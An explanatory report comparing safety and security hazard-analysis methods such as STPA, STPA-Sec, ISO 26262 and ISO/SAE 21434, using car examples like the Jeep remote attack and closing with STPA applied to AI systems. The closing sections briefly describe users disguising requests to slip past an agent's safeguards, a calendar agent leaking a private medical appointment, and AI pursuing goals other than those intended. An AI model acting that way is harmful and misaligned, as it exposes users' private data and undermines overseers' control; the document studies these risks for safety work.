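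The emphasis is partly deliberate. Leveson thinks that security specialists concentrate too much on protecting information and neglect other losses, such as a power plant's lost output. Howard, by contrast, objects that STPA and its extensions treat security as secondary to safety. Both can be right, since a hospital that buys insulin pumps has to prevent overdoses and protect medical records.

The easiest fix is to include secrecy when defining the system's purpose. In an STPA of the link between a ship and its remote controller, Omitola defined the link's purpose as "timely, confidential, and correct communication" of navigation data and route updates. Leaked data then counts as a failure from the first step of the analysis. Shapiro's privacy variant, STPA-Priv, similarly replaces losses with "adverse consequences" for privacy.

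Yu's own version, STPA-DFSec, also changes the diagram. Analysts draw the flow of data between functions such as "encrypt", "transmit" and "check signature", rather than the commands and feedback drawn in STPA. They ask what would happen if each function did not run, ran under the wrong conditions, or took too long. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the available computing power and the communication links.

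Yu tested STPA-DFSec on a system that lets a driver lock and unlock a car with a phone. The phone communicates with a door controller over Bluetooth and also with a server. The vulnerabilities were that a stranger could control the doors unnoticed, that the owner could not control them, and that sensitive information could leak.

The analysis identified four insecure behaviors for the function that encrypts the phone's messages to the server. The phone could skip the encryption but report success, use a forged key, use an algorithm that an attacker had altered, or take so long that the exchange failed. The delay could happen because an attacker was tying up the phone's processor or because the phone had accepted a message that was too long.

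Yu also analyzed the phone key with STPA-Sec, starting from the same losses and vulnerabilities, and again found a leak. In one insecure control action, the phone registers with the server successfully but exposes the user's account name and password. One scenario that could cause this is an eavesdropper intercepting and decrypting the message. This weakens the objection that STPA-Sec cannot deal with confidentiality, since the analysis identified the leak once "sensitive information is leaked" was listed in step one.

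STPA-DFSec, the data-flow version, mainly helped to locate the problem. STPA-Sec had one scenario for malicious changes to the phone's software, while STPA-DFSec had three, in which the phone skipped the encryption, used a forged key, or ran an altered algorithm. Conversely, a single flaw in the encryption or transmission functions can affect three commands, because registering, logging in and unlocking the door all use them. Yu recommends STPA-DFSec to engineers who design the technical structure and STPA-Sec to those who decide what the system should do.

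The phone key is a weak test of either method. Yu calls it a "toy example", and the same researchers performed both analyses. Independent teams might have found different things. The researchers also excluded design errors and random hardware failures, so the comparison covers only attacks and doesn't show whether a data-flow diagram helps find accidents. Neither method ranks its scenarios. Yu suggests borrowing a scoring system for that, such as the one from EVITA, a project on protecting the networks inside cars.

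## How do carmakers analyze faults and attacks on the same vehicle?

Carmakers analyze faults and attacks in separate procedures, which come from international standards that divide the work by the cause of harm. STPA and STPA-Sec don't rank their scenarios, but each of these procedures ends with a rating, which carmakers need because it determines how much design work and testing each problem gets.

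### One braking event, four standards

Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking, in which software uses a radar and a camera to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes. On a clear highway, the car brakes hard and a truck hits it from behind. The standard that applies depends on why the car braked.

| Standard | Cause of harm | Why the car braked |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A malfunction | A damaged chip in the radar reports an obstacle that isn't there. |
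| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but is inadequate, or foreseeable misuse | The radar detects a steel bridge, and the software takes it for a stopped truck. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An error in an AI component | A neural network trained on too few night scenes takes a shadow for a pedestrian. |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attack | An outsider sends a false braking command over the car's internal network. |

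ISO 26262, the oldest of the four, dates from 2011 and covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition, explicitly excludes the systems' "nominal performance". ISO 21448 therefore covers cases such as a radar that confuses bridges with trucks even though every part works.

*A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (Sini and Violante, 2020) describes how engineers use the preliminary version of ISO 21448. They classify driving situations as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown. The worst situations are both unsafe and unknown. Once testing reveals one, engineers can make it rarer or less harmful.

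ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components, whose errors can come from gaps in the training data as well as from broken parts or coding mistakes. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

The current editions are ISO 26262:2018, ISO/SAE 21434:2021, ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on drafts of at least two parts of the third edition of ISO 26262 on October 14, 2026. That timing fits the forecast in UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would not appear before 2027. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025), Krzeszewski expected work on the second edition of the attack standard, ISO/SAE 21434, to start in 2026 and last at least three years, with no change in scope.

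### The Jeep recall and UN Regulation 155

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. They got in through the entertainment system's cellular connection. They then rewrote the firmware of a chip that joined this system to the car's internal network, which let them send messages to the parts that control the car's movement. They disabled the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl with a truck coming up behind it. Later, in a parking lot, they disabled the brakes and the car slid into a ditch.

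No part of the Jeep had broken. Engineers looking for malfunctions would have had little reason to study the entertainment system, because a failed radio doesn't hurt anyone. The system was dangerous because it shared a network with the engine and brakes.

Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It mailed owners USB drives with new software, and the cellular carrier, Sprint, blocked the route the researchers had used. Fiat Chrysler said it had found no defect and that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, prolonged physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. Even if all of that was true, it offered little reassurance, because the next attacker could build on the researchers' work.

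In the European Union and many other countries, carmakers now have to look for such routes before they can sell a car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out what they must do:

- They must run a cybersecurity management system that covers each type of vehicle from development until the last one leaves the road. An approval authority certifies the system for up to three years.
- They must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of each vehicle type, consider every threat on the regulation's own list, and protect the vehicle against the risks they find.
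- They must test the protections before approval. The authority then tests a vehicle too, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high.
- They must watch for attacks on vehicles already sold and report to the authority at least once a year.

An authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete, and can later withdraw the certificate if the monitoring or the response is poor. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne, the regulation has covered every new vehicle in the EU since July 2024. Great Britain began applying it in June 2026, but only to new vehicle types. The United States does not apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists proposals from early 2026 to amend the rules for vehicles that another company converts or completes.

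Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation, but they do not have to. Under the regulation, approval authorities should employ people with suitable knowledge, for example of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as well as ISO/SAE 21434.

The list of threats includes accidents as well as attacks. An attacker might falsify brake settings or trick an owner or mechanic into loading malware, but staff might also fail to follow security procedures, administrators might share data by mistake, and worn computer parts might corrupt sensitive data. The law is about attacks, but it had to cover accidents too because accidents or innocent people contribute to the damage in several of these cases.

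### Rating the sensor fault

Engineers analyze malfunctions with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262. They start with the car's faulty behavior and combine it with a driving situation to get a "hazardous event". The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding road in the dark. With the damaged radar chip, the faulty behavior is hard braking with no obstacle ahead, and the hazardous event is hard braking at highway speed with a truck close behind.

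They then rate the event on three scales. The ratings here are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose differently.

| Criterion | Top of the scale | Rating for the braking event |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0 to S3) | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | S3, because a truck hitting a car at this speed can kill |
| Exposure (E0 to E4) | The situation makes up more than 10% of driving time | E3, because a truck is this close for between 1% and 10% of driving time |
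| Controllability (C0 to C3) | Fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm | C3, because neither driver has time to react |

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. The braking event scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so it gets level C.

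The engineers assign the level to a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard unless there is an obstacle ahead". The level determines how strictly they must design, check and test every part the goal depends on. At level D, for example, the hardware target is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation.

The exposure rating describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, not how often the radar will fail. The engineers assume that the fault happens, work out how bad it would be, and then design the radar so that the fault is rare enough. STPA also assumes that things go wrong, but its worst-case rule makes no allowance for situations that seldom occur. In this example, the exposure rating lowers the result by one level, because a rating of E4 would have produced level D.

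Different teams may disagree about that rating. Sini and Violante describe HARA as mainly brainstorming that depends heavily on the engineers' experience and gives results that are hard to repeat. They tried to make it more objective with a driving simulator, rating severity by the difference in speed between two colliding vehicles and controllability by the time left before impact.

Their test case was also an emergency braking system, but they examined only its failure to brake and deliberately left out unintended braking. An analyst using STPA would have had to consider both, since "absent" and "given wrongly" are two of the four types of unsafe control action. A team can use STPA inside the ISO 26262 process. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration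 (NHTSA), combined STPA with two older methods. Its hazards include "potential unintended vehicle deceleration". The combined analysis produced eight safety goals and 198 more detailed requirements.

### Rating the remote attack

Now suppose that the radar works correctly, but an outsider makes the same car brake by a route like the one in the Jeep. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes its steps, which apply to the example as follows.

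The engineers list the assets, or things worth protecting, such as the integrity of the braking commands on the car's internal network. They describe the damage if that integrity is lost, which is again a truck hitting the car. They rate the impact as severe, the highest level on a scale that also includes negligible, moderate and major. They then describe the threat, a false braking command, and trace the path an attacker would take from the cellular network through the entertainment system to the brakes.

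Next they rate how feasible the path is. The standard gives three example methods, and the most detailed assigns points for five kinds of difficulty. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table shows the points for an attacker who has to discover the path, as Miller and Valasek did over more than six months, and for one who repeats a published method.

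| Factor | Discovers the path | Repeats a published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than six months (19) | Up to a week (1) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the car | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0) | Unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 25 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |

Finally, the engineers combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. When the impact is severe, the standard's example matrix gives, for the same car, a 2 for the attacker who has to discover the path and a 5 for the one who repeats it. The engineers can then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another company or accept it.

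Fiat Chrysler's description of the Jeep attack used nearly the same factors (knowledge, access and time) and covered only the first attackers. Breier and Hou found a similar jump for attacks that use physical equipment. They calculated that the feasibility of disrupting a software check with an electromagnetic pulse ranged from very low to high, depending on whether a method was already known and how much access the attacker had to the vehicle. They recommend rating hardware attacks as if the attacker were repeating a known method, because a car can stay on the road for more than a decade and methods spread in that time. This is sensible for remote attacks too, but it would push many ratings to the top of the scale, making them less useful to engineers deciding what to fix first.

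The simplest of the three methods in the standard avoids this problem but creates another. It rates an attack's feasibility only by how the attacker reaches the car, so network attacks always rate high and attacks that need physical access always rate very low. In 2016 Miller and Valasek plugged a laptop into a Jeep and turned its steering wheel while it was moving at speed. This method would rate that attack "very low" whether the connection took months of laboratory work or a few minutes with an ordinary cable.

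People in the industry have also complained about the points. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who reported that the scores are inconsistent and often unrealistic, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Both procedures therefore depend on judgments that a second team may not share.

### Where the two analyses meet

The radar fault and the false command lead to the same collision, so the two teams can share one description of it. They also have to rate the injuries the same way, because ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to base safety impact ratings on the severity classes in ISO 26262. An S3 injury, for example, counts as severe in both analyses.

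After that, the ratings have little in common. Exposure depends on driving conditions, while feasibility depends on the attacker and the car's design. The fault was rated level C instead of D because trucks are seldom so close. An attacker who can see where the car is could wait for a truck to get that close, so the attack's rating shouldn't be lowered for the same reason. Controllability is also uncertain, since an attacker who sends the braking command may be able to disable the pedal the driver would use to override it.

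A successful attack can also affect many cars at once. *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive* notes that someone who has broken into one vehicle may be able to use the same method on every vehicle of that model, or on everything the manufacturer sells. In contrast, a radar chip that fails in one car does not cause others to fail. The exposure scale counts the driving time of a single car, so it does not account for an attack that makes a thousand cars brake in the same minute.

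The threat analysis also covers more kinds of damage than the hazard analysis. Its impact ratings include financial loss, loss of a vehicle function and loss of privacy, so it covers the theft of a driver's address book, which the hazard analysis would leave out because nobody is hurt.

As a result, the teams get a level C from one procedure and a risk value of 2 or 5 from the other, and neither standard includes a method for converting between them. There is disagreement about whether a common scale is possible.

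A component with a good safety rating can still be vulnerable to attack. A common protection against random faults is to have two processor cores carry out the same calculation and compare the results. Breier and Hou cite processors of this kind, certified for level D, that researchers have shown to be vulnerable to deliberately induced faults. A random fault is unlikely to affect both cores in the same way, but an attacker can keep inducing faults until one does.

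Some remedies work for both causes. If the software brakes only when the camera confirms what the radar reports, a damaged chip cannot stop the car, and someone who fakes the radar signal has to fake the camera image too. UN Regulation 155 suggests comparing data from different sources as a defense against manipulated sensors. But the comparison does not stop the attacker in the example, who bypasses both sensors by sending the braking command directly. To block that attack, the brakes have to check that the command came from the emergency braking system.

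Someone has to compare the two analyses to notice this. The current ISO 26262 requires carmakers to maintain communication between the people responsible for safety and those responsible for cybersecurity. Its two examples of what they should tell each other are that a security problem might violate a safety goal and that a security requirement might compete with a safety requirement. ISO/SAE 21434 similarly requires channels for exchanging relevant information between cybersecurity and related disciplines.

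Neither standard requires a joint analysis, a shared list of hazards or a meeting at a fixed stage of the design. In Johnson and Kelly's terms, the standards call for linked analyses but let each company decide how to link them. A carmaker could comply by having the two teams meet weekly or with much less contact, in which case the teams might overlook the attacker who bypasses the radar and camera.

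### SAHARA

Analysts can link safety and security more closely by adding threats to the hazard analysis itself. *SAHARA* ("security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment"; Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) comb
ines HARA with STRIDE, the Microsoft checklist that other researchers added to STPA.

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, list five steps. Applied to the braking example, they work like this:

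1. Engineers carry out the usual hazard analysis, which gives the goal that the car must not brake hard without an obstacle, and its integrity level.
2. They use STRIDE to look for possible attacks. Under "spoofing", they find the false braking command.
3. They rate the resources and know-how the attack needs, and how critical its effects would be.
4. They combine the three ratings into a security level, which helps them decide how many countermeasures the threat deserves.
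5. They pass the threat to the safety analysis if its criticality rating is above 2, which means that it may violate a safety goal.

The false braking command could kill someone, so it goes to the safety engineers. Copying the driver's address book is rated less critical, and the security engineers handle that threat alone. SAHARA therefore specifies which findings one team must hand to the other, which the standards leave open.

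Information flows mainly from the security analysis to the safety analysis. Safety engineers learn which attacks threaten their goals, but security engineers do not learn from the final step which faults might make an attack easier. SAHARA also rates the attacker's effort on only two factors, resources and know-how, while the standard's points system uses five. It has no separate rating for the time spent searching for a weakness. The security level and the integrity level remain separate, so a threat that reaches the safety analysis still has no suitable exposure rating.

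There is little evidence that SAHARA works. Chockalingam and colleagues list only one application, to a battery management system, and judge that the method helps engineers identify risks but not analyze or evaluate them. *strideSEA* (2025) criticizes SAHARA for assessing impact only qualitatively and for not recommending security controls.

Other researchers have linked the procedures at different points. *Technical Report* (2022) describes how Förster and other Bosch engineers derive parts of the threat analysis from the results of the hazard analysis. *SaSeVAL* (2021) links the procedures in testing, where engineers use the safety concerns from the hazard analysis to choose which attacks to try. In the braking example, they would test false commands to the brakes before attacks on the radio's playlist.

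*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes the most unified analysis. Engineers draw a control structure and look for unsafe or insecure control actions, much as in STPA. They rate every loss scenario in a single risk matrix, then translate the result into an integrity level for one standard and a security risk level for the other. This guarantees that the safety and security teams work from the same scenarios, but it assumes that one matrix can rate both hardware faults and deliberate attacks.

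### Drivers who misuse the car on purpose

All these procedures cover component faults and outside attackers on the network. The driver is harder to classify as either, since the carmaker intended the driver to control the car.

Careless drivers are the easiest to account for in the analysis. Engineers can foresee that some drivers will stop watching the road because the car steers itself, and ISO 21448 covers this kind of misuse. Sini and Violante also say that a hazard analysis must examine foreseeable incorrect use. The usual remedies are warnings or a sensor that checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

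Some drivers defeat the sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel. In 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a weight that Tesla owners attached to the wheel for this purpose. This misuse was plainly foreseeable, since a company was making money from it. But it was also deliberate, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it classes as "feature abuse". Engineers may therefore expect drivers to cheat the sensor even though the standard doesn't cover it.

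The weight could instead count as an attack. Breier and Hou say analysts easily overlook the owner as an attacker, because ISO/SAE 21434 rates harm to road users and an owner who tampers with a car might seem to harm nobody else. They include owners when the damage affects other people, as when an owner disables a safety monitor or a speed limiter. Owners are also well placed to attack, because they have unlimited time with the car and can buy spare parts to practice on. UN Regulation 155 lists a similar threat, in which someone uses a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's reading. By that standard, a weight that falsifies a steering wheel sensor's reading belongs in the threat analysis.

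None of the four standards covers a driver who deliberately steers into a crowd. The car has not malfunctioned, its functions are adequate, nobody has tampered with a sensor or a message, and the driver is using the steering wheel as its designers expected. Society relies mainly on licensing, policing and criminal law to prevent such attacks, and carmakers have seldom had to treat an authorized driver's orders as a threat.

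Developers of AI agents do have to plan for deliberate misuse by users, and the car standards leave out the case closest to theirs. A user who disguises a request to get it past an agent's safeguards resembles the owner with the weight, and a threat analysis could treat that user as an attacker who feeds the system false information. But a user who openly tells an agent to empty someone else's bank account resembles the driver steering into the crowd. The command comes through the proper channel from a person with the authority to give commands, so checking its source, the remedy for the false braking command, would not stop it.

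## Do joint methods find more than separate ones?

There is fairly good evidence that STPA finds problems older safety methods miss, but much less that a joint analysis finds more than a safety team and a security team working separately. Most published comparisons leave out security, and the rest usually cover one small system.

Young and Leveson, citing careful comparisons with methods such as fault trees and FMEA, say that STPA finds the loss scenarios those methods find, finds many others in which no component fails, and appears to need less time and fewer resources. The *STPA Handbook* also mentions comparisons with event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure, and with HAZOP, in which a team asks how each part of a process could deviate from its design. Leveson points out in the *STPA Primer* that hardly anyone has scientifically evaluated the older methods, most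 of which are more than 50 years old. That criticism is fair, but it also means that outperforming those methods is weaker evidence for STPA than it seems.

Some of the comparisons come from STPA's own developers. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the standard safety process in aviation, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. According to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), with STPA they found hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. This result may not hold for an ordinary team, because a method's inventor is likely to use it unusually well.

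The nuclear industry has been more cautious. A document published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says only that STPA can be more effective for hazards with systemic causes. The Electric Power Research Institute studied ways to assess digital controls and concluded that no single method was adequate. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining STPA with fault trees.

### An experiment with 21 students

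Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no controlled experiment that compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA, so they ran one at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write safety requirements for the software. Few of the students had any background in safety analysis, and nobody told them what the researchers expected to find.

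| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced significantly more requirements than either of the other methods. It also took significantly longer, which contradicts the claim that it needs less time. But the groups using STPA reported about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA in only 23% more time, so they spent less time on each one. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

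The experiment doesn't support the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. If STPA had found every requirement and the researchers had counted each one once, its share would have been 100%. Instead, the three shares add up to 100%, so either no two groups reported the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. In either case, the figures don't show that STPA found everything the others did.

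There were also only nine reports to compare, one for each combination of method and system. No second group used STPA on the anti-lock brakes, for example, so it is hard to know how much two groups with the same method and task would have differed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that the sample was small and that students may not represent professionals. They planned to repeat the work with industry experts.

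### Flaws that the original teams had missed

The strongest result in STPA's favor comes from a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). The participants came from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA, and more than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

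The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. They saw the flaws and safety events that had emerged in use only after their analysis, and neither they nor the original safety teams had known about these beforehand. With STPA, the participants had found real flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that the original teams had overlooked.

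This is better evidence than a count of requirements, because the flaws were real and the participants did not know about them in advance. It is still unclear how much STPA contributed. Someone else had already analyzed the systems, and a second team using the standard methods might also have found something new, but the project had no such team. Since the systems were known to have flaws, the results are also weak evidence of how often STPA would raise false alarms about a sound design.

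The people reporting the results also had a stake in them. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors. Many of the conclusions are opinions that participants gave in surveys and interviews. For instance, most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX's automation more reliably than current practice, but they already knew why the aircraft had crashed.

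### What happens when security is included

Young and Leveson announced plans for a more direct test of STPA-Sec, comparing it with the work of real red teams using traditional techniques such as attack trees. Red teams attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Young and Leveson expected to finish by spring 2014 but do not appear to have published the results.

The most detailed comparison that appeared is in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, a paper by Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) for the European Safety and Reliability Conference. They returned to a three-meter model of an autonomous ship that they had analyzed a year earlier with STPA and STPA-Sec. They had valued the method's attention to how safety and security affect each other but suspected that it overlooked some threats, so they tried adding five techniques that security analysts use to model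 threats.

| Added technique | What the analysts draw | New threats found |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | How data moves between components | 5 |
| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse each intended use | 2 |
| Attack tree | The different ways to achieve one attack | 1 |
| Business process diagram | The steps in operating the boat | 1 |
| Socio-technical security model | Who depends on whom, and for what information | 0 |

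Most of the five threats in the first row were unencrypted links between components. The business process diagram revealed a different kind of threat, a dishonest operator who installs a keylogger to learn the boat's movements and cargo.

This is the strongest result against relying on STPA-Sec alone. The same people analyzed the same boat with an ordinary security technique and found threats they had missed with STPA-Sec, even though they had used the extra prompts Schmittner and colleagues devised for STPA-Sec. They had also listed "loss of information" among the losses at the start. In Yu's study of a phone that unlocks a car, listing leaks in step one was enough to find one with STPA-Sec, but that phone exposed the password while carrying out a command. The boat's commands covered its position, speed, course and access to its systems. Data that travels without any of those commands is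 easy to miss, even when loss of information is on the list of losses.

Torkildson and colleagues also asked whether security analysis should come first. They drew a fuller data flow diagram before looking for unsafe control actions, including connections such as a 4G link that had not seemed relevant to steering the boat. They found more messages that needed encryption, including those from the cameras to the controllers. They concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks, and recommended analyzing security both before and after safety.

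That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The second analysis differed from the first in its order, but it also added a data flow diagram, and the analysts had had a year to get to know the boat. Any of these could explain the additional findings. The analysts mainly found links that needed protection, and they did not show how many of these could cause a collision.

Other studies mostly show that a joint method is workable. Sayers, Feighery and Span (2020), in *A STPA-Sec Case Study*, describe how two US Air Force Academy cadets spent a semester applying STPA-Sec to an imaginary small drone, with help from an instructor, drone operators and other specialists. The cadets produced security requirements that they could trace back through the analysis, so beginners with good support can evidently use the method. The project did not test whether they would have found less with another method.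 Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017), in *SAFE and Secure*, argue for their rival method mainly from its design, which treats accidents and attacks alike. That design is a sensible reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that analysts would find more with it.

Literature reviews can't fill this gap, because nobody has run the experiments they would have to summarize. Kriaa and colleagues surveyed joint approaches for industrial control systems in 2015, and Chockalingam and colleagues compared the characteristics and applications of such methods. Reviews like these help an engineer choose among methods, for example by separating those that start with safety from those that start with threats.

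### Google's outages

Google began using STPA in 2020 to help keep its services running. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites Falzone and Thomas's 2021 account of the pilot. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. According to that account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Prevented incidents are a much better measure than the number of items on a list. But the claim that the analysis would have prevented these incidents is a judgment by people who already knew about them. The engineers would have had to find the right defects among everything else the analysis produced, and their colleagues would have had to fix those defects in time.

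A 2021 outage shows the kind of problem Google is looking for. A program that trims unused computing quotas received too low a usage figure for one critical service and scheduled a cut to that service's quota. The program waited several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to send an alert, and the cut caused a major outage. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) reports that Google's engineers have since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many systems, finding hundreds of scenarios with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis.

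Google's best-documented case is a planned system for showing road closures on Google Maps, described in *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). The system would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and add whatever had changed. If it once failed to add a closure, that closure would be in both lists at the next comparison, so the system would never try again and might send drivers down a road closed for a parade. The analysis began before anyone had written the code and took 26 engineer-hours. The team corrected the design before the flaw could cause an incident, and they estimate that fixing it after launch would have taken months.

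In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says the design had looked simple and reviewers had approved it. He then asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time, and together they found about three gaps. So in this case STPA did better than an ordinary design review. They didn't try another structured method, so we don't know whether one would have found as much. Google has also adapted STPA to commercial software, for example by considering the cost of each remedy when deciding what to fix, so Google's results are partly evidence for its own version.

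None of these cases involved an attacker. They support the claim that STPA finds design flaws cheaply, and they leave the security extension untested.

### Different analysts, different findings

Google's experience also shows how much depends on the analyst. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a two-day workshop on drawing control structures, where the instructors found it very hard to teach people how much detail to include. A later three-day workshop covered all of STPA, but most attendees did not go on to try it on their own systems. Holthaus says beginners need guidance from someone experienced.

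Analysts draw the control structure early, so differences there affect every later step. An analyst who leaves out a controller will not examine its commands, and one who draws 100 boxes may not finish the analysis. Even experts may disagree, as they did in Hulme and Stanton's study of accident analysis.

This makes it hard to interpret studies in which a second analysis finds something new. If two teams using the same method would each find things the other missed, a second team will usually add to the list, whatever method it uses. Simply having a second analysis might partly explain the five extra threats to the model boat and some of the flaws in the FAA project.

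Counting findings makes the problem worse. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman judges STPA effective because its first step identified 14 inadequate control commands. Readers can't tell whether 14 is a good result without knowing how many there were to find. A team can also raise its count by splitting one problem into several or listing many trivial ones.

A fair test would need several teams for each method, all given the same amount of time to analyze a system whose flaws and successful attacks only the organizers know. Some teams would use STPA-Sec. In others, safety and security specialists would work separately, and a third set would do the same but exchange findings at fixed points. The organizers would score each team on how many known problems it found and how many false alarms it raised. The FAA project has already shown that professionals will take part in a blind exercise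 like this, though it tested only one method and had no attackers.

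## What has control-structure analysis found in AI systems?

Researchers who have drawn control structures for AI systems have mostly found problems in the parts surrounding the model. Some commands have no named owner, some interventions come too late, and some safeguards gradually stop fitting the model they were designed for. These findings come from diagrams and documents, and there is little evidence yet of how often the problems occur in practice.

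In a control structure, an AI agent is both a controller, because it gives commands to its tools, and a controlled process, because its user and developer give commands to it. The insulin pump's computer was in a similar position between the wearer and the motor. Its programmers had fixed how it turned a glucose reading into a dose, whereas an agent chooses many of its own steps.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list and change events and send email. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. With the user's permission, the agent moves the meeting, but its email to the user's colleagues mentions the appointment. No attacker is involved and every tool works. The unsafe control action is the agent's command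 to send an email that contains private information.

Doshi and colleagues turn this hazard into a rule that an email must not contain data that is private from its recipient. A separate program would enforce this before any email is sent. Another rule requires the agent to email every attendee after it changes an event, because failing to tell them would also cause a loss. They checked the rules on a formal model of the agent and its tools. The checking software quickly found a leak without the rules, but once they were added it found none in the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They have not yet built the enforcement program for a real agent, and it would work only if the data had the right privacy labels.

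An AI system's role can also depend on the organization that uses it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump whose algorithm learns each patient's needs, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sepsis warning is only feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program is in effect controlling the doctors, and a false alarm becomes an unsafe control action.

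Unlike the ordinary pump, the learning pump can also change its dosing as it learns. A developer can similarly retrain a model. In either case, the existing safeguards may no longer be adequate. STPA teams normally assume that a system's capabilities will stay the same after the analysis, so Rismani and colleagues added a class of loss scenario for these changes. They also broadened the losses to include patients' privacy and artists' creativity, but kept the four steps of STPA. None of their three systems was an agent.

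### Causes around the loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists how AI could make control fail at each point in a simple control loop. People are the controller in this loop, and the AI is part of the process they control.

| Part of the loop | Examples of AI-related causes |
|---|---|
| How people decide what to do | They react more slowly than the AI acts, relax safeguards after a period without accidents, or refuse to shut the AI down because too much depends on it. |
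| People's process model | They misjudge what the AI can do, miss a change in its behavior after an update, or wrongly believe that it has the goals they intended. |
| The process that contains the AI | The AI gives its goals different priorities from the intended ones, or pursues other goals altogether. |
| Commands and feedback | A command takes too long to carry out, or feedback is late, missing or false. |

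Analysts can use the list as prompts in step four of STPA, much as they use STRIDE to think of attacks. Barrett and colleagues apply the list to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. In one scenario, the AI learns to recognize plots by better signs than the keywords its operators chose. When the operators notice it skipping conversations that contain those keywords, they order it to flag them, which makes it worse at finding plots. The order is an unsafe control action, and the operators give it because they understand the task less well than the AI does.

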